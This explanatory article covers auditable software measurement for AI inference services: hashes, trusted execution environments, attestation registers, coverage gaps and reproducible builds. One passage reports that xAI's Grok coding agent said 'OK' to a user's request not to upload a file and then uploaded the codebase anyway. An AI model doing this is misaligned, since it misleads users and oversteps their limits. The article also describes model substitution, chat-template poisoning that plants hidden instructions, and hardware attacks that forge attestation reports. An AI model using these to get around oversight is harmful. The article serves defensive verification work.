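# Reproducible builds and auditable software measurement for AI inference stacks

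## What an audit of an inference service has to show

An AI inference service runs a trained model on its own machines and answers users' requests over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one example, and many smaller companies sell similar access to openly published models. The company that runs the service, the operator, can tell customers which model it uses, what software surrounds the model and what happens to their messages, but customers, outside evaluators and regulators can seldom check these claims. Auditable software measurement is a group of techniques that make such checks possible. Hardware in the server records and signs a fingerprint of the software the server has loaded, and the server sends the signed fingerprint to anyone who asks. An outsider can then compare it with the fingerprint of software whose source code is public, provided that building the source always produces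 exactly the same program. A build process with this property is called a reproducible build.

Without such techniques, a user has only the text of the reply to go on. The user cannot check whether it came from the model that the developer names or from one that a routing service substituted to save money, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). An outside evaluator knows which model it tested but cannot confirm that the public receives the same one, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call it infeasible for users to repeat the computation themselves. Users of a proprietary model also lack its weights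 (the numbers that training produced).

### What goes wrong when nobody can check

Many operators give users some control over whether the company keeps or reuses what they send, but these controls don't always work. In a case from July 2026, Cereblab found that xAI's Grok coding agent uploaded the whole codebase it was working on to xAI's servers, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The upload included the full Git history, which records every earlier version, so it also contained passwords that programmers had deleted long before. When users told the agent never to upload a file, it answered "OK", but the upload began anyway. Turning off the option to improve the model with uploaded code had no effect. xAI later added an option to opt out of data retention and committed to deleting the code it had kept. A careful user can detect an upload because it starts from their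 own computer, but users can't check whether xAI has deleted the code from its servers.

Operators have a financial motive to swap the model they sell for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited eight models from each of three resellers. They sent a fixed set of queries to each of these 24 endpoints and compared the answers with a database of answers from known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed. Two of the three that sold GPT-5 gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The evidence is statistical. On test endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions.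 Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 resellers. Ordinary quality checks would have done worse. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, which scores 42.9% on a test of doctoral-level science questions where the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%. Their scores differ widely only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4%.

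Testing an inference service's replies can raise a suspicion, but even with better statistics it can't establish what ran on the server. A dishonest operator can send a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as both hard to detect and profitable. *API-TAIL* also warns of the opposite error, in which an auditor flags an honest operator who runs the right model with settings that differ from the auditor's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that this risk is real. It perfectly separated two providers of the same Qwen model, one declaring 16-bit numbers and the other 8-bit numbers, using only the text of their replies. The experiment could not determine whether the precision or some other difference between the providers was the cause.

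Safety evaluations have a similar problem, because the system that evaluators test may differ from the one the public uses. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. Two 2025 reports from the Future of Life Institute describe later checks by Anthropic. According to *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, Anthropic compared outside testers' initial findings with its own results for the snapshots and the final version. According to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it ran its last rounds of evaluations on the version it released. Both claims may be true, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for them.

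Other companies share this weakness. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined whether outsiders could connect the model name a service returns to the snapshot in the safety report and the content policy for that snapshot. It found no complete chain at any of the nine companies it studied, all of which serve their own models. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) would have developers state which of the tested versions, if any, was identical to the deployed one. This would make the claim precise but not checkable. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that auditors run the safety benchmarks inside protected hardware and publish signed results, so that users could verify that they had reached the audited model.

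### What an inference stack consists of

Even a user who knew the model for certain would know only part of what produced the answer. In August 2025 Anthropic warned that users of Claude Opus 4.1 might have seen "lower intelligence" and malformed responses. The cause was a rollout of its inference stack, which the company then reversed, as Willison (2025) recorded on his weblog. An inference stack is everything that takes part in answering a request. From the bottom up it looks roughly like this:

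| Layer | What it contains | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The code inside the chips and the code that starts the machine | Chip makers, server makers, cloud companies |
| Operating system | Bootloader, kernel and system programs | Linux distributions, cloud companies |
| Drivers and libraries | The software that lets programs use the graphics processors (GPUs), and the mathematical routines | GPU makers, open-source projects |
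| Serving engine | The program that loads the model and answers requests with it, such as vLLM or SGLang | Open-source projects, often with the operator's changes |
| Configuration | Launch options, numerical precision, hidden instructions, the chat template | The operator |
| Model weights | The trained numbers | The model's developer |

A change to one layer of the stack can alter a model's answers while every other layer stays the same. Near the bottom of the stack, the security firm Eclypsium tampered with a model's weights in memory through the small auxiliary computers that help run a data centre, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack works only with certain security settings switched off, and Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied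 that strong memory protections block it. The chat template, near the top of the stack, is the text pattern that a serving engine wraps around a user's message before the model processes it. In August 2026 Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw framework that let a malicious web page poison the template and plant lasting hidden instructions in a locally running model, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. No one had reported a real attack by then.

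Several parties are involved in these layers. The operator runs the service. Software suppliers, from large companies to volunteer projects, write the programs. The hardware maker builds the processors and embeds in them the keys that sign reports. The user sends requests, and an auditor checks the operator's claims for users or for a regulator. One company may fill several of these roles, and an operator often rents its machines from another company. Developers may also distrust operators. A developer that lets others run its model wants assurance that their administrators cannot copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a seller's account, emphasizes this concern.

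### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

Programmers write source code, which people can read. The build is the step in which a compiler and other tools turn that code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Reviewers read the source but the server runs the binary, so an audit needs some way to show that the binary was built from that source.

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and a brute-force search would take around 2^128 attempts. An auditor can therefore check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes. The hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether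 the file is safe.

A digital signature links the hash to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The check does not show that the message is true, and if the private key leaks, a thief's signatures look the same as the owner's.

Model weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a verifier may want to check one part without reading the rest. A Merkle tree allows this. For example, four blocks of data, b1 to b4, have hashes h1 to h4. Hashing these in pairs gives h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The root of the tree is H(h12 ‖ h34), and a change in any block changes the root. A verifier who has b3 and the root needs only h4 and h12 to recompute the root and confirm that b3 belongs under it. With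 a million blocks, a proof contains about 20 hashes.

Operators commonly distribute a serving engine as a container image, a package that holds a program together with the libraries and files it needs. The image consists of several file archives and a configuration. A manifest lists the hash of each, and the manifest's own hash, called the image's digest, identifies the whole package. A name such as "latest" is a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time.

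A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a complete virtual machine, according to *They don't care about this*, a study of TEE software by Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026). The hardware or its firmware records a measurement, which is a hash of the code and data that the machine loads. On request, the TEE produces an attestation report that contains the measurement and is signed with a key in the hardware. A verifier (a client program, an auditor or a separate service) checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value, called the reference value. RFC 9334, which describes the roles in remote attestation, calls the report "evidence" and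 the user who acts on the verifier's result the "relying party".

GPUs can be checked too. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip at manufacture, and its verification service checks the GPU's report together with the main processor's, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes. The key that decrypts the model can stay outside the machine until the check succeeds. However, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a meeting on verifying AI systems, today's implementations are typically unsuitable for running models with several terabytes of weights at scale.

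### The argument in five premises

Suppose an operator publishes its source code and lets every user request an attestation report. The report gives users good reason to believe the operator's promises only if five things are true.

1. The hardware that signs the attestation report is genuine and uncompromised. Otherwise a forger can sign a spotless measurement while the machine runs something else.
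2. The measurement covers everything that decides what the service does. Otherwise the operator can slip a new instruction into an unmeasured chat template, and the measurement stays the same.
3. The measurement equals a reference value that everyone sees. Otherwise the operator can hand one journalist the value of a version that stores prompts, and hand everybody else the value of a version that does not.
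4. The reference value comes from the published source. Otherwise a supplier can publish clean source and provide the value of a binary with a backdoor.
5. Competent reviewers have found that the source does what the operator claims. Otherwise the code may write every prompt to a file, in plain view, on a line that nobody has read.

Conclusion: the service runs reviewed code that keeps the operator's promises.

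If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, since an honest operator keeps its promises whether or not anyone can verify them, but the user has lost the reason for believing it. The premises also differ in how an outsider can check them. If the build is reproducible, anyone with the source, the build instructions and a suitable computer can test whether the source yields the reference value. An outsider can check whether everyone sees the same value by looking it up in a transparency log, a public, append-only record whose operator cannot remove or change an entry undetected. Deciding whether the measurement covers enough requires knowledge of how the particular service works. No calculation can establish that a chip is sound or that a reviewer was competent.

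Researchers have already broken the signing hardware. In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The cloud company controls the firmware that starts a server, and that firmware has to lock the settings that route memory traffic. A malicious version skips the two calls that do this, so the processor fails to set up the table that guards protected memory but still reports success. This let the team read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports that made a malicious image pass for a trusted one. AMD has since listed firmware updates.

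The five premises also tacitly assume that the attestation report comes from the machine the user is talking to, since genuine hardware is of little use if another machine answers. Researchers under Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to the encrypted connection between client and server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. None of the seven prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data to a compromised one. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, was among the affected systems.

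Reproducible builds link a reference value to source code. In their slides for *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Malte Poll and Paul Meyer list the layers of a protected virtual machine and ask who vouches for each. Without reproducible builds, they warn, "every trusted software vendor can run an attack" by supplying the reference value of a malicious binary. The verifier can then confirm that the binary is authentic but has no insight into the code. If one party builds everything from source instead, everyone else has to trust that party.

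Few users will read the source or run a build. Wilde and colleagues think this acceptable because a few skilled people can inspect the code, rebuild it and publish reference values for everyone else to rely on. Their scheme depends heavily on how well those people review the code. A serving engine is a large program, and attestation confirms that the reviewed version is running, even if that version has faults. In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on a NEAR AI server where requests in confidential mode were visible, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

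## How running software is measured

Two of the five premises are that genuine hardware signs the attestation report and that the report's measurement depends on everything that shapes the service. Whether they hold depends on how the machine produces the measurement.

A server starts in stages. Its firmware loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel then loads the workload, the programs the server is there to run. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a measured boot, in which the machine hashes the boot process, the operating system and the workload's binaries, and the hardware signs the results. Each stage hashes the next before starting it, so nothing runs until the machine has recorded its hash.

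### The extend operation

The record sits in a register, a small storage slot that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend it, which means combining the old value with the hash of a new component:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

Suppose that a machine loads firmware F, a kernel K and an application A, and that the register starts at zero. It then takes these values:

R1 = H(0 ‖ H(F))
R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(K))
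R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(A))

If H is SHA-384, which is related to SHA-256 but has a longer output, R3 is only 48 bytes long, yet it depends on every bit of all three components and on their order.

A toy version replaces the hash with the rule new = (7 × old + component) mod 101, where the firmware is 12, the kernel is 30 and the application is 45. The register starts at 0 and goes to 12, then 13, then 35. If the machine loads the application before the kernel, the register ends at 24. If it skips the kernel, the register ends at 28.

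The toy version also shows why the rule has to be a cryptographic hash. Suppose an attacker loads a doctored kernel, 31, so that the register ends at 42. The attacker can calculate that one more extension, with 44, brings the register to 35, the honest machine's value. With SHA-384, finding such a value would take around 2^384 attempts. The attacker can't erase the kernel from the record either, because the hardware has no command for returning the register to an earlier value while the machine runs.

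These measurements depend on the first component, because doctored firmware could load a bad kernel and extend the register with the hash of a good one. The processor, or code that its maker controls, therefore has to hash the firmware before it runs.

Nobody can recover the list of components from the final value, so the machine also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that records each component and its hash. The log needs no protection of its own because a verifier repeats the extensions listed in it and compares the result with the signed register. A mismatch means the log is wrong.

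### Launch measurements and run-time registers

A launch measurement covers the memory that the cloud company's software fills in before a protected virtual machine executes its first instruction, and it does not change after that. A run-time register starts at zero, and software inside the virtual machine extends it while loading more software. The processor maker's code computes the launch measurement, but a run-time register is only as accurate as the software that extends it. An auditor who confirms from the launch measurement that this software is trustworthy can therefore trust the register too.

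AMD's SEV-SNP provides only a launch measurement. According to AMD's specification, firmware on the processor computes it one 4-kilobyte page of memory at a time. For each page, the firmware hashes a structure that contains the digest so far, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's type, access permissions and address, so the measurement changes if the cloud company moves a page to another address, even if the contents stay the same. The firmware measures a 2-megabyte page as a series of 4-kilobyte pages, so the cloud company's choice of page size doesn't affect the measurement, and an outsider can calculate the expected value in advance. For some page types, the firmware uses zeros in place of the contents hash, so the measurement shows that such a page exists at a certain address but not what it contains.

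The memory at launch may hold little more than firmware, so the kernel has to be measured indirectly. QEMU, which many clouds use to run virtual machines, has documentation that describes how to do this for SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. The launch digest is the hash of the firmware, a table of kernel hashes and the initial processor state, joined end to end. The firmware later checks the kernel it receives against the table and stops if they differ, so the measurement also depends on the kernel.

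Intel's TDX has a launch value, called MRTD, and four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3 (Intel, 2025). The TDX Module, Intel software that the cloud company cannot tamper with, computes the launch value. Adding a page to the virtual machine enters the page's address into the hash, and a separate command enters its contents in chunks of 256 bytes. The loader may leave a page's contents out of the hash if the virtual machine will wipe the page anyway. A final command closes the measurement, and attempts to add more pages then fail. The run-time registers start at zero and follow the extend rule with SHA-384. Linux exposes these values as files. The launch value is read-only, and writing 48 bytes to a run-time register's file extends the register instead of replacing its value (Linux kernel documentation, 2025).

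An AWS Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer starts beside a rented server, with no lasting storage, no outside network connection and no way to log in. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). PCR0 covers the enclave's image file, PCR1 the kernel and the first startup files, and PCR2 the application. PCR3 identifies the rented server's access role, PCR4 the server itself, and PCR8 the certificate that signed the image. The tool that builds the image prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, so anyone who can rebuild the image can recompute them, as AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* demonstrates with a cryptographic library. PCR3 is simpler to recompute because it is the SHA-384 hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the name of the role.

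| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch values | One, of 48 bytes | One, of 48 bytes | Separate values for the image, the kernel and the application |
| Run-time registers | None | Four | None among the six values that AWS lists |
| Values that the host sets at launch | A 32-byte field | Fields for the owner's identity and configuration | Hashes of the parent server's role and identity |
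| Who signs | Firmware on the processor | An Intel-certified signing program on the same machine | AWS's own virtualization software |

The host (the cloud company's software) sets certain fields at launch, and the hardware signs them without checking them. These fields are useful if the host puts the hash of a configuration file there and the measured software starts only if its configuration file matches that hash. The verifier can then read the expected hash from the signed report.

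TDX can also measure different software in different clouds. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that on Microsoft's Azure the TDX launch value covers a layer of Microsoft's own software. The customer's operating system is measured only in a second set of registers, which that layer maintains. An auditor who knows only that a system runs on TDX therefore can't tell which software the launch value covers.

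### From the kernel to disks and containers

An operating system and a serving engine can take up tens of gigabytes on disk. Hashing all of it at every start would be slow, and someone could still alter the disk after the check. The Linux feature dm-verity avoids both problems. It divides a read-only disk into blocks and arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that section one described for model weights. The kernel needs only the root hash to start. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root, and the read fails if they do not match.

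The overhead is modest. A 40-gigabyte disk has almost ten million 4-kilobyte blocks. Each block can hold 128 SHA-256 hashes, so the tree has four levels, and the kernel keeps recently used parts of it in memory. The system's builder can put the root hash on the kernel's command line, the options that the firmware passes to the kernel. A launch measurement that includes the command line then also covers the whole disk.

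Tinfoil, a company that sells inference inside protected virtual machines, applies the same idea to its configuration. A public file lists the container images, the version of the virtual machine, the resources it may use and the root hash of the model's disk. Tinfoil embeds the SHA-256 hash of this file in the kernel command line. During boot, the measured software checks that the file on disk has this hash before it starts the containers. An operator who swaps a container has to edit the file, which changes its hash and therefore the command line and the measurement.

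dstack, an open-source framework for running containers in protected virtual machines, also measures the deployment file, but at a later point. The file names the containers and their settings. Software in the virtual machine hashes the file as it starts the application and extends the result, called the compose hash, into RTMR3. The launch value can then stay the same for every application on dstack's operating system, while RTMR3 differs from one application to the next. An auditor has to check both, because a correct compose hash is worthless if a doctored operating system reported it.

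*Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of dstack, counts application developers and administrators among the possible attackers. dstack's key service therefore issues an application's key only when the attestation report matches the application's digest in a public registry. Unregistered software can still run but can't obtain the key.

The hash of a deployment file covers the containers only if the file identifies each one by its digest. If the file uses a movable label such as "latest", whoever controls the label can replace the serving engine without changing the measurement.

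### How a GPU reports its firmware

The GPU does most of the computation for a language model, but the measurement of a virtual machine on the main processor doesn't cover the GPU's own memory and firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include the GPU. A GPU without built-in protection can become an extension of the protected environment on the main processor. A GPU with built-in protection, such as Nvidia's H100, encrypts its traffic, shuts off debugging functions that could expose memory, and produces its own signed report. Usually, a protected virtual machine decrypts the user's prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU.

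An Nvidia GPU in confidential-computing mode records hashes of its firmware as it starts. The driver in the virtual machine sends a random number and requests the hashes through SPDM, a standard protocol for querying devices. The GPU returns the hashes and the random number, signed with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. The verifier compares the hashes with reference files that Nvidia publishes and signs for each release of its driver and GPU firmware. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that Nvidia released. Much of that firmware is available only as a binary, so outsiders have to take the reference values from Nvidia instead of rebuilding them.

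The GPU's report doesn't cover the model or the programs that the serving engine later sends to the GPU, so an auditor has to cover these through the main processor's measurement. Large models add a difficulty because they run on many GPUs at once, and prompts and weights pass over the links between those GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of the scope of their paper.

An operator could also present a good report from the main processor together with a good report from a GPU in another machine, so the verifier needs evidence that both reports come from the same machine. Tinfoil's virtual machine checks every attached GPU with Nvidia's verification tool during boot and does not start if one fails. The virtual machine's measurement covers the code that performs this check, so a client that accepts the measurement can conclude that the check took place without seeing the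 GPU's report.

*OpenPcc* (2026), a research prototype built on Intel TDX and an H100, uses a verification service outside the machine to examine both reports and sign one token that covers both processors. The token also includes a public key that the virtual machine generated at startup. The client does not have to check each processor itself, but it has to trust the verification service. In both designs, SPDM also sets up an encrypted session between the virtual machine and its GPU. An operator who swapped the GPU later would break that session.

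### What a verifier checks

Before a client program sends a prompt to a service running in a virtual machine on an AMD processor, it generates a previously unused random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server. The virtual machine hashes the nonce together with the public key for the connection and puts the result in a 64-byte field that AMD's specification reserves for the virtual machine's own data. The firmware copies this field into the report without interpreting it, then signs the report.

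The client first checks the report's signature. Each chip signs with its own key, AMD certifies that key, and the client has AMD's root certificate built in. A host can set up the machine to withhold signatures, in which case the firmware fills the signature field with zeros and the client has to reject the report.

Intel's chain of certificates is longer. The processor first protects the report with a secret key that never leaves the chip, so nobody elsewhere can verify it. A small signing program on the same machine checks the report and signs a version for outsiders, called a quote. According to Intel, a second program certifies the signing program's key, and Intel certifies that second program. Nitro's chain ends at AWS.

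A complete chain shows only that a certified key signed the report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have extracted such keys and forged reports that pass every cryptographic check, and that Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside what their products defend against. Operators respond by keeping the machines in guarded data centres, and some cloud companies also sign a statement that a machine is in one of their data centres. Users who rely on this statement have to trust the cloud company, which weakens the assurance when that company also runs the AI service.

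The client next checks the patch level, which is the version of the processor's security firmware. AMD's firmware derives the signing key from the version it reports, which can't be higher than the installed version, so an unpatched chip can't report itself as patched. The client still has to set a minimum version. AMD's updates against the Fabricked attack, which let attackers forge reports, protect only clients that reject reports from older firmware. Intel's reports give both the current version of the TDX Module and the version in use when the virtual machine was created. If the earlier version had a known flaw, an attacker may have tampered with the virtual machine before the update. The client should also check that debug mode is off, since a host can look inside a machine running in that mode. A Nitro enclave in debug mode reports PCRs that are all zeros, which won't match the expected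 values.

The nonce shows that the report is fresh. Without it, an operator could record a report from an unmodified machine and replay it after changing the software. The client recomputes the hash of its nonce and the server's key and checks that the report contains that hash.

Producing a new report for every request takes time, so some designs reuse them. *OpenPcc* stores signed tokens at a gateway, which reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request with realistic storage times. An impostor who copies a stored token gains little, because the impostor lacks the private key that matches the token's public key. However, the client loses current information about the patch level, since a token issued in the morning cannot reflect a flaw that AMD or Intel announced at noon.

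The client then compares the measurement with its reference value. With TDX, it also compares the run-time registers. If the software's loading order varies between starts, the client replays the event log before comparing the registers.

Finally, the client checks that it is talking to the machine described in the report. Tinfoil's virtual machine generates its connection key in protected memory and never releases the private half. The client compares the connection's public key with the one in the report and sends nothing if they differ. Web pages can't inspect the connection's key, so in browsers Tinfoil encrypts the body of each message to a second key that the report also covers. Linking the connection to the report is easy to get wrong, and all seven methods that the TU Dresden researchers tested failed.

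Some services pass a request through several protected machines, each of which must verify the next. Tinfoil's client checks a router, and the router checks the machine that holds the model before forwarding the prompt. The router repeats its check at intervals and whenever that machine's key changes.

### Coverage

An input is anything from outside the virtual machine that can affect what the service does. A measurement covers an input if nobody can change the input without changing a value in the report or causing measured software to reject it. The kernel is covered when the launch measurement includes its hash. A container image is covered when the measured system refuses any image whose digest differs from the one in a measured file. Coverage concerns only changes to an input and does not show that the input is safe.

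The table below shows the most common inputs to an inference service.

| Input | When it enters | Whether the measurement normally covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Before the virtual machine runs | Yes, at launch |
| Kernel and command line | During boot | Usually, at launch or in a run-time register |
| Configuration | When the service starts | Only if measured software hashes the deployment file or checks it against a measured hash |
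| Environment variables | When a program starts | Yes if a measured file sets their values, no if the operator supplies them separately |
| Hardware tables | Before and during boot | Depends on the table, the firmware and the cloud |
| Downloaded files, including model weights | After boot | Only if measured software checks them against a measured hash |
| Code generated at run time | While the service answers requests | No, although the measurement may cover the program that generates it |

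Environment variables are short pieces of text that programs read when they start. On Linux, one of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load an extra library before its own. An operator who can set this variable after the measurement can insert any code into a serving engine without changing the engine's hash. Auditors of WhatsApp's Private Processing found a gap of this kind. Banning environment variables isn't practical, because operators often use them to pass in passwords and access keys that they can't put in a public file. A careful design fixes the names of the permitted variables in the measured file and lets the operator set only their values.

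The host gives each virtual machine tables describing the hardware it supposedly runs on, including one that lists the processor's features. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the launch measurement on SEV-SNP leaves out this table's contents. AMD's firmware checks the values for safety and rejects those that fail, but the documentation warns that this protects the guest only if the kernel uses the checked table throughout its boot.

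Another set, the ACPI tables, describes devices and power management, and it can contain small programs that the kernel runs. An attack called BadAML uses such a program to read and write the virtual machine's private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems has reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Firmware for TDX can extend the tables into RTMR0, which would reveal a change. The post criticizes Google's cloud for not publishing signed reference values for the tables, which leaves customers with nothing to compare the register with.

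Downloaded files are the largest gap in the launch measurement of an AI service. A serving engine may fetch a model, a tokenizer or even Python code when it starts, after the processor has taken the measurement. Tinfoil covers the weights by putting their root hash in the measured configuration file. The measurement does not cover its optional storage volumes for customers. These are encrypted and protected against alteration, but an operator could restore an older copy of the disk. The harm depends on how the service uses the data. Restoring an old list of banned users could let someone back in, which is more serious than losing recent chat history.

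Code that a program generates while it runs can't be hashed beforehand because there is no file yet. Serving engines, for example, compile GPU code at startup or during use. A verifier can still infer that this code matches its source, but only if the measurements cover the compiler and all of its inputs.

Designers can also reduce the number of inputs that the measurement must cover. Tinfoil's router binary includes a list matching each model to its public code repository, so the company can't point a model at another repository without releasing a router with a new measurement. Tinfoil's ordinary servers supply only the network addresses of machines that might hold the model. A false address can make a request fail, but the router still checks whatever machine answers.

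The more a measurement covers, the more often it changes, because a change to any covered part changes the result. Including the identity of a particular server, as PCR4 does on Nitro, gives every machine its own reference value. Cloud companies may leave parts out to keep the measurement stable. For example, AWS offers attestation for its ordinary virtual servers through a component called NitroTPM, two of whose registers would normally record the early boot code, which AWS controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that these registers always hold constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. Customers' checks keep working after an update, but the registers cannot reveal a malicious change to the same code.

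To judge coverage, an auditor must list the inputs, trace each one to a measured value or a check by measured software, and decide whether any that can't be traced could cause the operator to break a promise. If the operator promises to delete prompts, for example, a variable that turns on logging is crucial, but the number of processor cores usually isn't.

### Signatures on releases and tests of behaviour

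A measurement identifies the software a server loaded, whether or not anyone approved it. A publisher's signature on a file doesn't show which file a given server is running, and it remains valid even after the publisher finds a serious flaw and replaces the file.

Nitro's PCR8 measures the certificate that signed the image. AWS recommends using it with PCR3 in rules about which enclaves may use an encryption key, because those rules keep working when the software is updated. This helps a company that controls its own signing key. Checking only PCR8 gives an outside auditor much less assurance, because the operator can sign a version that stores prompts without changing PCR8. The auditor needs to check PCR0, which changes with the image.

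Behavioural tests show how a model replies, but a server that also copies every prompt elsewhere could give the same replies. A measurement can rule out that server if it covers the copying code or the setting that turns copying on, and if someone has read the code. A measurement does not show whether the model gives safe medical advice. Even in ordinary use, measurements and replies do not always change together. Rebuilding an engine with only a stored date changed produces a different measurement, though the engine may answer identically. An engine with an unmeasured setting for numerical precision can give different answers under the same measurement.

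## What a reproducible build requires

The fourth premise is that the reference value comes from the published source, and an attacker can break that link during the build. In December 2020, news broke that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion software while the company was compiling it, causing a severe data breach at several branches of the US government. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) cites the case to explain why outsiders should be able to repeat a build and compare the result with the file they received. Outsiders need the source to do this, and Orion's was private.

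### The definition and its neighbours

*Definitions*, published by the non-profit project Reproducible Builds, which popularised the method, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". Source code usually means one revision in a version-control system, or an archive of files. The environment includes the versions of the compiler and libraries, the build options, and any environment variables that affect the result. Artifacts are the files that the build exists to produce, such as programs, packages or disk images, but usually not logs.

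A claim of reproducibility means little until the publisher specifies which attributes of the environment matter and which files are artifacts. The project advises publishers to keep the list of attributes short. Lamb and Zacchiroli are stricter and require every build from an agreed source and set of dependencies to give identical files, whatever the environment. Josefsson (2025), in *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary*, thinks the inputs and environment hardly matter, because users benefit only when somebody can obtain the same bits. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, separately defines a "verified reproducible build" as one that an independent party has reproduced. An auditor needs a verified build, because a build that nobody has repeated provides no evidence about the binary on the server.

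The source of one build is often the output of another. Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* gives the example of a container image made from Debian packages, which often come from source archives, which come from a Git repository. Reproducing the image from its recipe shows that it contains those Debian packages, but not that the packages came from their own source. The fourth premise needs a match at every step.

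Several neighbouring terms describe other properties of a build:

| Term | What it requires | Why outsiders may still get different bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic build | Identical inputs always give identical output | An input may be something that only the publisher has, such as a private compiler |
| Pinned build | The instructions fix the exact version of every dependency, ideally by hash | A pinned compiler can still write the current time into its output |
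| Hermetic build | The build can read only the inputs that its instructions declare | Parallel tasks may finish in a different order each time |
| Semantically reproducible build | Two builds behave the same way | The term allows the bytes to differ |

A rebuild that is only semantically reproducible won't match the server's measurement, but an auditor can still check the server in two steps. The auditor first uses the published binary's hash to confirm that the server runs that binary, then compares the binary with a rebuild, using a program that ignores harmless differences. *No Snake Oil* (2026) tested such a program on Python packages. Only 19.1% of one tool's rebuilds matched the published file byte for byte, but the program accepted 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. The auditor has to trust the comparison program, and an attacker can try to hide a change among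 the differences it ignores. Participants in a Reproducible Builds workshop excluded special comparison programs from the definition of reproducible builds and advised publishers to remove the variable parts during the build instead.

### One changed date

Suppose a C program prints its compilation date using `__DATE__`, which the compiler replaces with the current date. Alice compiles the program on 1 October 2026 and Bob compiles it the next day, with the same compiler and libraries, in a directory of the same name. Their binaries are identical except that Alice's contains the text `Oct  1 2026` and Bob's contains `Oct  2 2026`.

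Bob now compares the hashes of the two binaries. SHA-256 mixes every bit of the input into the whole output, so changing one character flips about half of the 256 output bits. For example, the hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273, while the hash for the character 2 begins d4735e3a. Bob learns that the binaries differ but not by how much, so he can't tell a changed date from a backdoor. If Alice runs her binary on an attested server, its measurement won't match the reference value that Bob calculated.

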